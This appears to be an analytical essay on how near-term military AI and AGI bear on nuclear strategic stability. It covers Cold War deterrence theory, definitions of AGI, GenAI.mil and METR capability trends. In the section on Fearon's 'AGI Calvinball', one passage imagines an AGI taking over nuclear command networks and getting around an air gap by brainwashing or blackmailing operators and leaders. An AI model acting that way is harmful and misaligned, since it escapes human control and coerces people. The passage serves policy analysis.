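# AGI and Near-Term Military AI in the Analysis of Strategic Stability

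## Strategic stability and what an analysis of it needs

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed rival feels pressure to strike first or to escalate. American strategists developed the idea during the 1950s, after realizing that a government might start a nuclear war mainly because it feared that its opponent was about to start one. Analysts now apply the idea to military artificial intelligence (AI), but they disagree about which AI to study. Some study only systems that armed forces already have or can describe in detail. Others include artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, or superintelligence, which would perform nearly all of them far better.

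Studying AGI raises different questions from studying near-term military AI, and leads to different advice. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, leaves AGI aside and covers programs such as early-warning classifiers, which decide whether sensor data show a missile launch. Engineers would have to train such a classifier on simulated data, because no large record of real nuclear attacks exists. An adversary might feed it false signals, and the officers on watch might believe it when they should not. The article favours keeping people involved in early warning and agreements between rivals to share information about accidents.

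When the concern is a rival's future superintelligence, an analyst has to ask whether a government would fight now to avoid being helpless later, and training data and watch officers have little bearing on the answer. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who argue that the prospect of such a system could tempt a great power into a disarming attack. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals threaten to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance.

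### From surprise attack to stability

In 1946, the Americans Bernard Brodie and William Borden drew opposite lessons from the atomic bomb, as Michael Gerson recounts in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), a collection of essays from the US Army War College. Brodie saw nuclear weapons as a threat to cities and expected that the ability to retaliate would prevent war. Borden expected each side to attack the other's nuclear forces, in what is now called a counterforce strike, and thought a well-planned surprise attack could be decisive. If Borden was right, a large arsenal gave no protection unless it could survive a first strike.

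In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, of the RAND Corporation, found that the United States probably lacked a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. He calculated that 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the B-47 bombers that the United States planned to move overseas in a war. The Soviet Union had about that many bombs in 1953, while the United States had 1,169.

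Until the United States had safer bases, President Eisenhower's answer was to strike first if a Soviet attack seemed imminent. Strategists then supposed that Soviet leaders would reason the same way, which turned a military problem into a theory. Gerson points out that they had little or no evidence for this. But if they were right, the vulnerability of either side endangered both. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears could drive two rational players to war. The version in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) opens with a householder who meets an armed burglar downstairs at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

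Each side should therefore want its enemy's retaliatory force to be safe as well. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, told puzzled senators that he was pleased to see the Soviets developing invulnerable forces.

### Competing definitions

The word "stability" has never had one settled meaning. A panel that advised Eisenhower in 1955 foresaw a time when each superpower could destroy the other no matter which struck first, and called this a period of "instability". Later strategists saw the same condition as the defining feature of stability.

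Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the New START arms talks with Russia, distinguished three uses of "strategic stability", as James Acton reports in Colby and Gerson's collection. The narrowest covers crisis stability, meaning the absence of pressure to strike first during a confrontation, and arms-race stability, meaning the absence of pressure to build more or different forces in response to a rival. A broader use covers the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states, and the broadest covers peaceful relations in general.

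Acton prefers an even narrower definition, in which the only motive that counts is the fear that an adversary might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Crisis instability and arms-race instability are then the same reaction to that fear, and differ only in how long a government has to act. Within minutes, it can fire its weapons. Within hours or days, it can put its forces on alert, as China did in October 1969, when its defence minister believed that a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent. Over years, it can build mobile missiles.

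In the broad sense used in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, stability means that war comes only if somebody deliberately chooses it. The choice between this definition and Acton's narrower one has practical consequences for AI. Suppose an autonomous patrol boat sinks a rival's ship by mistake and the fighting spreads. The broad definition clearly counts this as a failure of stability, but Acton's does not, because nobody feared a disarming strike. Acton keeps his definition narrow because different dangers need different remedies. A state that fears for its missiles needs to protect them better, while one that relies on nuclear threats because its army is weak needs something else, perhaps conventional arms control. A measure that reduces one danger may increase the other.

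Governments, too, still disagree about what strategic stability means. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) traces the first agreed use of the term to a 1990 joint Soviet-American statement. Russian officials include conventional forces in it, according to Acton, and many Chinese writers doubt that the classic concept fits two powers as unequal as China and the United States.

Some strategists reject the whole approach because they think wars have political causes and seldom start from a misunderstanding about who is going to attack. Acton accepts this premise. He claims only that once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, neither side should feel compelled to fire first.

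A harder problem is that governments do not always want stability. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's work, describes a memo he sent to President Kennedy during the 1961 Berlin crisis, proposing the selective use of nuclear weapons to raise the Soviets' sense of risk, with the destruction of targets "incidental". Governments could be tempted to use automation for the same purpose. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports survey experiments with British members of parliament and the British public that found some evidence, not entirely consistent, that a nuclear threat is more credible or effective when a machine would carry it out. Analysts therefore cannot safely assume that every nuclear power will avoid dangerous automation.

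### Deterrence, preemption and prevention

Deterrence means using a threat to stop an opponent from doing something. The threat may be to punish an attack (punishment) or to prevent it from succeeding (denial). Lonergan, following Schelling, says that for deterrence to work, the opponent must understand the threat, believe it, and value what it puts at risk. He must also believe that he will escape punishment if he complies. A strong counterforce capability can undermine this last condition, since a government that expects to lose its weapons anyway gains little by restraint.

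Deterrence between nuclear powers rests mainly on the threat of punishment, and defences can weaken stability. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that a nationwide missile defence on either side generally erodes first-strike stability. A defence that would fail against a full attack might still intercept the few missiles an opponent has left after a first strike, and so make striking first more attractive.

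A government attacks preemptively when it believes its rival is about to strike, and preventively when it sees no immediate threat but expects the rival to be stronger later. American war plans in the 1950s included preemption, but Eisenhower rejected a 1954 study that recommended considering a preventive option, "deliberately precipitating a war" with the Soviet Union. Prevention figures heavily in arguments about superintelligence because it requires only a forecast, whereas preemption requires some sign of an attack.

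Launch on warning is close to preemption. A government fires after its sensors indicate an incoming attack but before the warheads land. The launch is retaliation if the warning is correct, but it starts the war if the warning is false.

### The inputs

To judge whether two rivals are in a stable relationship, an analyst needs to know five things.

1. The forces on each side, and how each side bases them. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, found that the type and posture of forces affect stability more than their numbers do, and that cuts alone might make matters worse.
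2. Each side's ability to find and hit the other's forces. An aiming error of two or three miles may mean nothing when the target is a large city, as Schelling observed, but it can save a missile in a concrete shelter.
3. Warning, which includes both the time between the first sign of an attack and its arrival and the frequency of false alarms. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, complained in 1958 about American bombers flying armed over the Arctic. Meteors, he pointed out, appeared on Soviet radars too.
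4. Command arrangements: who can order a launch, and whether the order would get through. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* counted surviving decision centres and protected communications among the things that retaliation requires. Strategists now group these under nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Soviet Perimeter system was one such arrangement. Once switched on, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker if it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and could not reach the leadership.
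5. What each side believes about all of this, including what it believes the other believes. An arsenal that nobody can destroy does not calm a government that thinks somebody can.

### How one change creates a reason to strike

Schelling considered two rivals with 400 missiles each, where each side needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate hard enough to deter an attack. If a missile destroys its target half the time, an attacker would have to fire more than 800 to leave the victim with fewer than 100. Neither side has that many, and a side that fired all 400 would have none left while its victim still had about 200. If the hit rate were 90 per cent instead, the attacker would need to fire only about 334 missiles and would keep 66 in reserve.

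Whether a state would attack depends on what it expects its rival to do. Schelling gave peace a value of 1 and a war in which both sides strike a value of 0. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, and *h* is below 1, so that neither side wants war for its own sake. If *p* is the chance that the rival will attack regardless, through irrationality or error, waiting is worth (1 − *p*) − *ph* and striking first is worth (1 − *p*)*h*. Waiting is better when *p* is less than 1 − *h*.

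In the table, *h* is 0.8 for a strike that disarms the victim. The less accurate missile cannot disarm the victim, so any attack with it ends in the war worth 0.

| Hit rate | Chance that the rival attacks | Value of waiting | Value of striking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 0.70 | 0 |
| 90% | 30% | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Better accuracy creates the incentive to attack first, which reassurance removes. The decision also depends heavily on *h*, the value a leader places on a successful nuclear attack relative to peace, which engineers cannot measure. A leader who thought such an attack half as good as peace would attack only if the chance of being attacked exceeded 50 per cent.

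In this model, if both sides know the numbers, neither has reason to attack until one of them crosses the limit, and then both do, so fear does not build up gradually. Schelling did find a gradual spiral when he included an imperfect warning system. A side that grows more afraid will launch on weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely to end in war. Its rival sees the greater danger and tends to lower its own standard of evidence. Schelling also said that improvements to warning systems are not always stabilising, which is relevant to proposals for better classifiers.

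Acton regards such models as useful but narrow. The Cold War versions included missile accuracy and silo hardness because analysts could measure them, but left out bad advice and misread signals. He also thinks a frightened state is more likely to use a few weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt a full disarming strike.

### Where AI could enter

AI could change all five inputs. It could alter the forces themselves, through uncrewed nuclear-armed bombers or submarines. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how machine learning, combined with better sensors, might expose submarines and mobile missiles, and how the same techniques might hide them behind decoys and forged data. Classifiers would affect warning. In command, software could advise decision-makers or take over steps they now perform. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic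 Stability* adds that faster conventional fighting might push governments towards launch on warning or towards delegating launch authority in advance.

Of the inputs to an analysis of strategic stability, beliefs are where AGI and near-term military AI differ most visibly. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive traces on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still doubted the result. According to the Modern War Institute essay, there will probably be no comparable way to detect the first superintelligence.

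## What makes a military AI system near-term, general or speculative

Writers on military AI do not agree on what counts as a superintelligence, and people would need to agree on that before anyone could detect the first one. Many of these writers divide the subject into near-term AI and AGI, but this single division combines four separate questions: how many kinds of task a system can handle, how well it performs them, how soon an armed force could put it into service, and whether anyone can describe it precisely enough to analyse it. The same system may look ordinary by one of these measures and remote by another.

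### Definitions of AGI and superintelligence

RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) without prescribing a definition of AGI. The editors noted that most of the resulting definitions describe a system that performs valuable or relevant tasks at least as well as a person could, over a general range of work and with a degree of autonomy. These shared elements cover generality and capability, but not when such a system might arrive or how much an analyst could say about it beforehand.

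The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets a higher bar for AGI, requiring performance at or above the level of human experts across a wide range of tasks. A system that matched an average staff officer at everything would meet the editors' standard but not this one. The article describes superintelligence as more capable than every human at everything, and concedes that no one knows how to define AGI.

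James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote one of the papers in the RAND volume, lists three levels of AI that other experts may want to distinguish. Current AI means machine learning and large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. AGI would come from breakthroughs that gave computers something like human-level, general problem-solving ability. Superintelligence would vastly exceed human analytical ability. Fearon uses "AGI" for all three levels because other authors have drawn revolutionary military conclusions from each of them, and he wants his replies to apply to them all. His remarks about "AGI" may therefore refer to software already on sale.

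He also doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence. He calls the claim that it vastly exceeds human ability "more of a placeholder than a definition", and he would rather begin with what such a system could not do.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz studies "use cases", meaning algorithms designed to complete a specific task. He contrasts them with AGI, which could follow broad, nonspecific instructions and design its own subsidiary algorithms to solve new problems. This description doesn't require human-level performance at every task. Read literally, it fits some coding agents that programmers already use, which take a loosely worded goal and write whatever smaller programs they need. Such an agent could count as AGI under Horowitz's description and still belong to the lowest of Fearon's levels.

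Horowitz explains why any such line tends to move. Researchers once thought that a computer able to beat people at checkers or chess would be intelligent. When computers did so, people called it programming, and the same thing happened with Go. "AI" therefore tends to mean whatever computers cannot yet do, which is known as the AI effect, and he thinks the problem is especially marked for AGI. If people relabel each new ability as ordinary software once it arrives, nothing can ever show that an analysis was wrong to leave AGI out. Horowitz recommends being as specific as possible about the application.

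*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) sorts systems by the institutions behind them. "Low-AGI" is commercial and open to the public, while "high-AGI" is a secret state asset for defence and intelligence. The scheme highlights who controls a system but does not help an analyst judge whether the system is near or far off.

### Why the four questions come apart

It is hard to tell from a description of a system's task how general the system must be, because a task that takes one line to describe may need very broad abilities. RAND held three workshops in 2017 for nuclear specialists and AI researchers. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, reported that participants who expected AI to change little were inclined to see decisions about nuclear escalation as "AI-complete", meaning that a computer able to outperform people at interpreting the evidence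 for such a decision would already outperform people in general. If they were right, a superhuman adviser on escalation could not be a narrow system, and anyone who studies one is studying AGI. The argument does not rule out a weaker aid that helps with part of the decision, such as estimating when a missile will land.

The level of capability that matters also depends on the purpose. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go, was superhuman at only one game. A system for tracking missile launchers could be destabilizing even if it made many mistakes. Geist and Lohn thought a nearly effective one might be more dangerous than one that already worked.

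Predictions about timing have a poor record even for narrow systems. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon expected that work on computer chess would lead to machines that could make strategic decisions in simplified military operations "in the near-term future". In the late 1980s the American Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile missiles. Thirty years later Geist and Lohn still described the target recognition and signal processing needed to find such missiles as forbiddingly difficult.

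A specified system is one whose task, inputs, performance and place in a military organisation an analyst can state, whether or not it exists. Geist and Lohn used a RAND model of attacks on mobile missile launchers to ask what would follow if a tracking system, which nobody had built, gave the attacker a launcher's exact location. The launcher could still drive away while the weapon was in flight. Covering one launcher would take three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton ones, on submarine-launched missiles with a ten-minute flight time. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by could do the same. Geist and Lohn concluded that the attacker would need forces very near the launchers, and that an agreement to keep such weapons at a distance might help.

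### Three hard cases

The table applies the four questions to three systems that fit badly on either side of the usual line, with superintelligence for comparison.

| System | Range of tasks | Capability | Time to fielding | How well an analyst can specify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as a staff aid | Very broad | Uneven | Already in service | Poorly, since users choose the tasks |
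| Sensor network that exposes submarines | Narrow | Would need near-complete coverage | Unknown | Task and inputs well, performance poorly |
| Agent that finds software flaws | Narrow job, often done by a general model | High on software that people can test | Available now | Task well, performance against a closed network poorly |
| Superintelligence | Nearly unlimited | Far above human, by definition | Disputed | Hardly at all |

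A staff officer can ask a general language model to summarise a report, draft an order or compare two plans. The model already exists, but an analyst cannot specify its task because it changes with every request. Its influence on a crisis would depend on which officers consult it, what they ask, and whether anybody checks the answers. A study of existing systems would include this model, but one restricted to systems with a specified task would have to leave it out or treat each use separately.

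The sensor network, by contrast, is narrow but speculative. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* discusses sensors placed in advance at chokepoints, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, which could give warning when a submarine carrying nuclear missiles passes. It also describes Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort that sought to build oceanographic datasets and train software to outperform people at tracking. These uses are narrow enough that an engineer could specify what each one has to do. But a submarine can still hide in the open ocean after crossing a line of sensors, and tracking a whole fleet continuously is much harder than detecting submarines at chokepoints. A study restricted to use cases, as Horowitz's is, can therefore still involve speculation.

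The agent that finds software flaws is harder to classify. Its job is narrow, but it may run on the same general model that drafts reports. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) mentions the company's work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to help cyber defenders, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Engineers can test such an agent on software they possess, but not on a rival's command network they have never seen, so they can only guess how well it would work there, which is its most important military property. The effect on stability also depends on how a government uses the agent. Repairing its own systems makes its forces safer, while stockpiling flaws in a rival's systems gives the rival a reason to worry.

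### What looked distant in 2017

Participants in the RAND workshops considered futures up to 2040 in which AI stalled, improved steadily, advanced sharply but remained fallible, or became superintelligent. Geist and Lohn wrote that most experts did not regard superintelligence as imminent or inevitable. They themselves also thought it had little relevance to nuclear strategy, since a benevolent superintelligence would save humanity from nuclear war and a hostile one would have many other ways to destroy humanity. This reasoning leaves out the years before a superintelligence exists, when governments only expect one. According to the proposal for MAIM, a great power might be tempted to attack during that period.

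Lohn and Geist (2018), in *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, described the AI that Americans then relied on to choose driving routes, help with scheduling and answer simple e-mails as "impressive to be sure, but specialized". They thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 one system could play parts of a military wargame at a superhuman level and another could advise on some aspects of escalation. Some participants were convinced that people would never let a computer influence a decision about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine growing comfortable with the idea, a difference that seemed generational.

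By late 2026, anyone with access to a commercial language model could ask it for advice about a crisis, whether or not the advice was good. Participants in the workshops had imagined an adviser that would earn trust by first performing well in wargames. General models came into use for other reasons, and officers can ask them military questions without any such test.

### AI capability in late 2026

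METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures AI ability by giving models tasks and estimating how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

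The trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But if METR's estimates of human working time were off by as much as individual workers differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

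Forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress. In January, when the leading model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already thought the prediction much too conservative. The 27-hour horizon reported in November exceeded it, on tasks that METR had made harder in the meantime.

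All of this concerns work that somebody can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can verify answers automatically and developers can use the results in training. It cautioned that progress on tasks without easy checks may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement, where results were weaker. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found progress on hard-to-score tasks too, so the gap is no reason to assume that models will remain weak at tasks that call for judgement.

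War differs from METR's software tasks in two further ways. A system for managing a nuclear exchange would have no real data to learn from, just like an early-warning classifier, although Geist and Lohn pointed out that people lack this data too. It would also face an opponent who wanted it to fail. A 27-hour horizon shows that a model can complete long programming tasks, but gives very little information about how it would interpret an ambiguous missile alert.

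AI that speeds up AI research could shorten every estimated timeline, but outsiders can check little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though much of that evidence was ambiguous. Newsroom America reports the main finding as a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress at the company.

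### General models in military use

The Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its personnel access to commercial AI models, in December 2025, initially for office work. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, describes one such use. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join the platform, and Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported its arrival on 31 August. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, explains that months of security testing came first and that the approval covers unclassified work. The delay was still short by military standards. The 2017 workshops had assumed that future weapons would resemble those already in development, because armed forces buy equipment slowly, but a model delivered over an existing computer network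 avoids much of that wait.

Published figures for the number of GenAI.mil users conflict. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). That same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from a top defence official that is hard to reconcile with Mazol's total. OpenAI had written in February that 3 million people used the platform, but that seems to be the number with access, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) presents it in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*.

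Even a reliable count would not show how well the armed forces use these models. Fearon observes that a new technology becomes a military capability only after thousands of further decisions about how to organise people around it, and the Pentagon is still making them. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that helps units such as the 82nd Airborne Division fit the tools into their work. According to Harper, personnel have built 100,000 agents on the platform. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, said the department was reconsidering how to integrate them. He also worried about a shortage of computing capacity and wanted smaller models chosen to suit each purpose. A smaller model with a fixed purpose would also be easier to specify.

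Mazol said the department would extend the most advanced models to its secret and top-secret networks. Max's distinction between commercial and state AGI already seems hard to maintain, since products designed for the public would be handling a state's most sensitive work. This does not put a language model in nuclear command. Horowitz judged that the integration of AI into the nuclear domain was at too early a stage to assess its effects empirically.

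Using AI for office work may affect how much people trust it in a nuclear crisis. Geist and Lohn worried that AI's success with routine decisions, such as those involving driving directions and simple e-mails, would lead people to trust it too much with nuclear ones. About half a million people in the US defence establishment now gain that kind of routine experience with general models almost every working day, and some of them may later advise commanders in a crisis.

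## The argument for studying only systems that can be specified

An analyst who wonders whether office use of language models will make officers too trusting in a crisis can at least find out which model they use, what they ask it and who checks the answers. Nobody can find out such things about a superintelligence. That difference is the basis of an argument for confining the study of strategic stability to systems that an analyst can specify. Different writers have supplied different parts of it. Put together, it has four premises:

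1. Anyone who claims that an AI system makes war more or less likely has to state what the system can do, who uses it and how a rival could counter it.
2. A hypothetical general system supplies none of these details.
3. Near-term systems supply enough of them.
4. Attention given to AGI comes at the expense of risks that already exist.

The premise about attention is independent of the rest of the argument, since someone could believe that analysts can study AGI well and still think they should spend their time on something else.

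### Fearon's "AGI Calvinball"

Schelling's missile example shows why it is reasonable to ask for details. Without knowing the hit rate, the size of each force and how many surviving missiles the victim needed, nobody could have said whether a more accurate missile gave either side a reason to attack.

James Fearon asks what happens when people discuss AGI without any such details, in a section of his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. The section is called "AGI Calvinball?", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. He supposes that AGI may have any ability the laws of physics permit. The imaginable threats are then endless, and there is no protection against them, since one can always imagine a further ability that defeats it. The only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AI immediately, everywhere, and by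 force if necessary. Racing to build AGI first would make little sense, because no safeguard could be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with such powers.

Fearon then works through a few moves and countermoves. If AGI could break into a rival's NC3 and disable it or take it over, the rival could "air-gap" the system by disconnecting it from outside networks. But AGI might get past the air gap by identifying the people who run the system and brainwashing or blackmailing them, or it might do the same to the country's leaders. Fearon says he isn't sure what anyone could do about that, though he also isn't sure that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in such a world.

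He then supposes that AGI produced a perfect missile defence. He doubts that physics and engineering allow one, and notes that nuclear weapons need not arrive by missile. A state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's territory and leave them there, perhaps using the same routes as drug traffickers. He says it "would really be something" if AGI could detect all the smuggling.

In the opening round, analysts can examine both the threat and the response. Engineers know how to disconnect a network and roughly how much inconvenience that causes. By the final round, the AGI is simply assumed to have whatever ability would defeat the previous response. This matters to a government choosing among options such as isolating its command network, buying more submarines and negotiating a treaty. If the imagined AGI defeats all of these, the analysis gives no reason to prefer one to another. Specifying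 that it can break into networks but cannot find submarines helps the government decide where to spend its money.

A sceptic can play Calvinball too, by assuming that a countermeasure will always be found. Fearon's argument about smuggled bombs comes close to this. Drug traffickers can tolerate losing part of what they ship, but the discovery of a single hidden nuclear weapon might start the war its owner hoped to deter. Anyone who argues that such weapons would preserve deterrence should explain how a government would hide them for years and keep control of them, just as anyone whose argument depends on a perfect missile defence should explain how it works.

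Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, makes a related complaint based on logic. Any conclusion follows from a statement combined with its denial, a rule logicians call the principle of explosion. Lindsay accuses Henry Kissinger and his co-authors of such a contradiction in Kissinger's last book, where they claim both that AI leaves leaders unable to trust their most solid intelligence and that it lets machines kill with little uncertainty. But these claims are compatible, because a missile can reliably hit the building an officer aims it at even if the officer is unsure who is inside. Fearon's objection is stronger because it applies even to a consistent story about AGI.

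Lindsay, who defines AGI as a single system that exceeds human ability in all areas, also puts the chance of it by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. If he is right, studying such a system is a waste of time, however well anyone defines it. But most of the papers that RAND commissioned set a far lower threshold for AGI, and his estimate does not apply to them.

### How far the objection reaches

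Fearon does not conclude that analysts should avoid studying AGI. He responds to the game by looking for things that AGI could not do, such as predicting a choice that a general makes by privately tossing a coin, and then argues at length that AGI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. His argument counts against unlimited assumptions, which analysts of AGI can avoid. Geist and Lohn avoided them by supposing that an attacker knew the exact location of every mobile launcher, holding everything else constant, and calculating how many warheads the attacker would need.

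So the second premise is true of the bare word "AGI" but not of a scenario with a stated ability. However, a general system good enough to track every launcher would probably be good at other things too, and the defender might use one of its own to design decoys. An analyst who assumes one ability at a time gets a clear answer but leaves out much of what would make the system general.

The first premise is also too demanding in some cases. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat an AI-assisted first strike. They reply that even an unjustified fear of such a strike might make governments quick to attack in a crisis. To support such a claim, an analyst needs evidence about what leaders believe, but does not need to specify what the system can do. A better version of the premise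 would require the analyst to explain how the danger would arise and to specify whatever that depends on.

### Why Lonergan studies existing technology

Lonergan limits her essay to existing technology, though she thinks many of her points could also apply to the next generation of AI. She regards AI as an enabling technology, more like electricity than a nuclear weapon, because it works through other things, such as a drone or an intelligence report. She observes that even people who expect superintelligence describe it by what it would do to hacking, biological weapons or robotics. On this view, the question of how "military AI" affects deterrence has no single answer until one specifies the system.

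Lonergan sorts current and likely near-term uses of AI into intelligence, decision support, weapons and nuclear command, and cyber operations. She expects no uniform effect on deterrence, because the same property of AI can both help and harm it. A threat that software will carry out by itself may be easier to believe, but the opponent also has to believe that it won't be punished if it complies, which is harder when nobody can call the software back. Similarly, a very fast punishment is hard for the opponent to block, but also hard for the side that launched it to stop. Better predictions about a rival's intentions should make deterrence easier, provided the algorithms are reliable and their data are not too biased.

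She also thinks it is much harder to deter a rival from developing a superintelligence than from using a particular military AI tool. A government making a threat has to say what it forbids, and it cannot describe a system that nobody has built or list reliable signs that a rival is about to build one. If everybody expects the system to bring an enormous advantage, the rival may accept almost any punishment to get it. The threat also assumes that there is a clear line between having the system and not having it, and that armed forces would know how to use it once it existed. Lonergan allows that a government might influence a rival by threatening its power supplies, data centres or access to advanced chips.

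A threat against a specific use, such as an AI-assisted attack on a command network during a crisis, is easier to express. But it is hard to define what counts as a deliberate violation when the software is opaque. Lonergan compares this to cyberattacks, where great powers have struggled to deter the development and use of cyber weapons in general but have done better at deterring specific attacks.

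Her reasoning about development analyses superintelligence without specifying the system, and depends on nobody being able to specify it. It also raises a problem for MAIM, which requires rivals to recognise a bid for AI dominance early enough to sabotage it. Researchers who studied only existing systems would have no reason to examine that problem, even though governments might soon have to decide whether to adopt such a policy.

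### Why Horowitz studies use cases

Horowitz's choice of use cases over AGI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* has more to do with language. People stop calling a program AI once it works, so he wants to discuss applications that will still be identifiable when they are no longer called AI. In early warning, for example, the capability is recognising a missile launch in sensor data, usually with a stated level of confidence. The users are the watch officers, and a rival's countermeasures include hacking the classifier or feeding it false signals.

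With these in place, Horowitz can ask why any armed force would hand early warning over to a machine completely. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, and military organisations want weapons that work and that they control. He can also suggest practical remedies. Armed forces could train operators in the limits of their software, and governments could negotiate an agreement on accidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. It would be hard to train operators in the limits of an AGI that has not been specified.

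However, specifying the system does not settle whether it is dangerous. A classifier might raise a false alarm that the officers believe. It might also spot a real launch sooner and give a president more time to think. Horowitz finds reasonable arguments on both sides and too little evidence to support even a tentative conclusion. Still, specifying the system gives him a clearer idea of what to look for. Someone with access to the classifier could measure how often it raises false alarms and how many minutes it saves.

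### How well outsiders know the systems in use

Few people have that access. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the risk researcher Seth Baum's definition of near-term AI as AI that already exists or that people are actively developing with a clear path to deployment. A system can meet this definition even if outsiders know almost nothing about it. One of Horowitz's own examples is Poseidon, a Russian underwater drone for carrying a nuclear warhead, and he reports a controversy over whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. Researchers still disagree about how the Soviet Perimeter system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

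Weapons that armies have used in battle are not much better documented. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, surveyed loitering munitions, which circle over an area, find a target and crash into it. They cite a 2023 count by Bode and Watts of at least 24 models in 16 countries. Governments and manufacturers were often vague about what the targeting software could do and whether anyone had used it in combat without human oversight. The phrase "human in the loop" did not clarify this, because it could now describe a person who presses a button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why. The paper leaves out weapons in space for lack of public information.

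Nevertheless, Simmons-Edler and her or his colleagues could still make an argument about stability.

If machines replace soldiers, a government that starts a war loses fewer of its own people and suffers less political damage, so small conflicts between major powers become more likely, and any of them might escalate. This argument depends on one property of the machines, that they keep soldiers out of danger. Details of the targeting software would matter much more to the question of whether a swarm might attack the wrong ship.

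Fast deployment compounds the problem of secrecy. The US Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set a target in its January 2026 AI strategy of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), Microsoft had needed 18 months to make GPT-4 available on the government's top-secret cloud. The department may miss its target, since ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil more than six months after OpenAI announced it. But if the department comes anywhere near 30 days, it will replace a model several times before an academic journal can publish a study of it.

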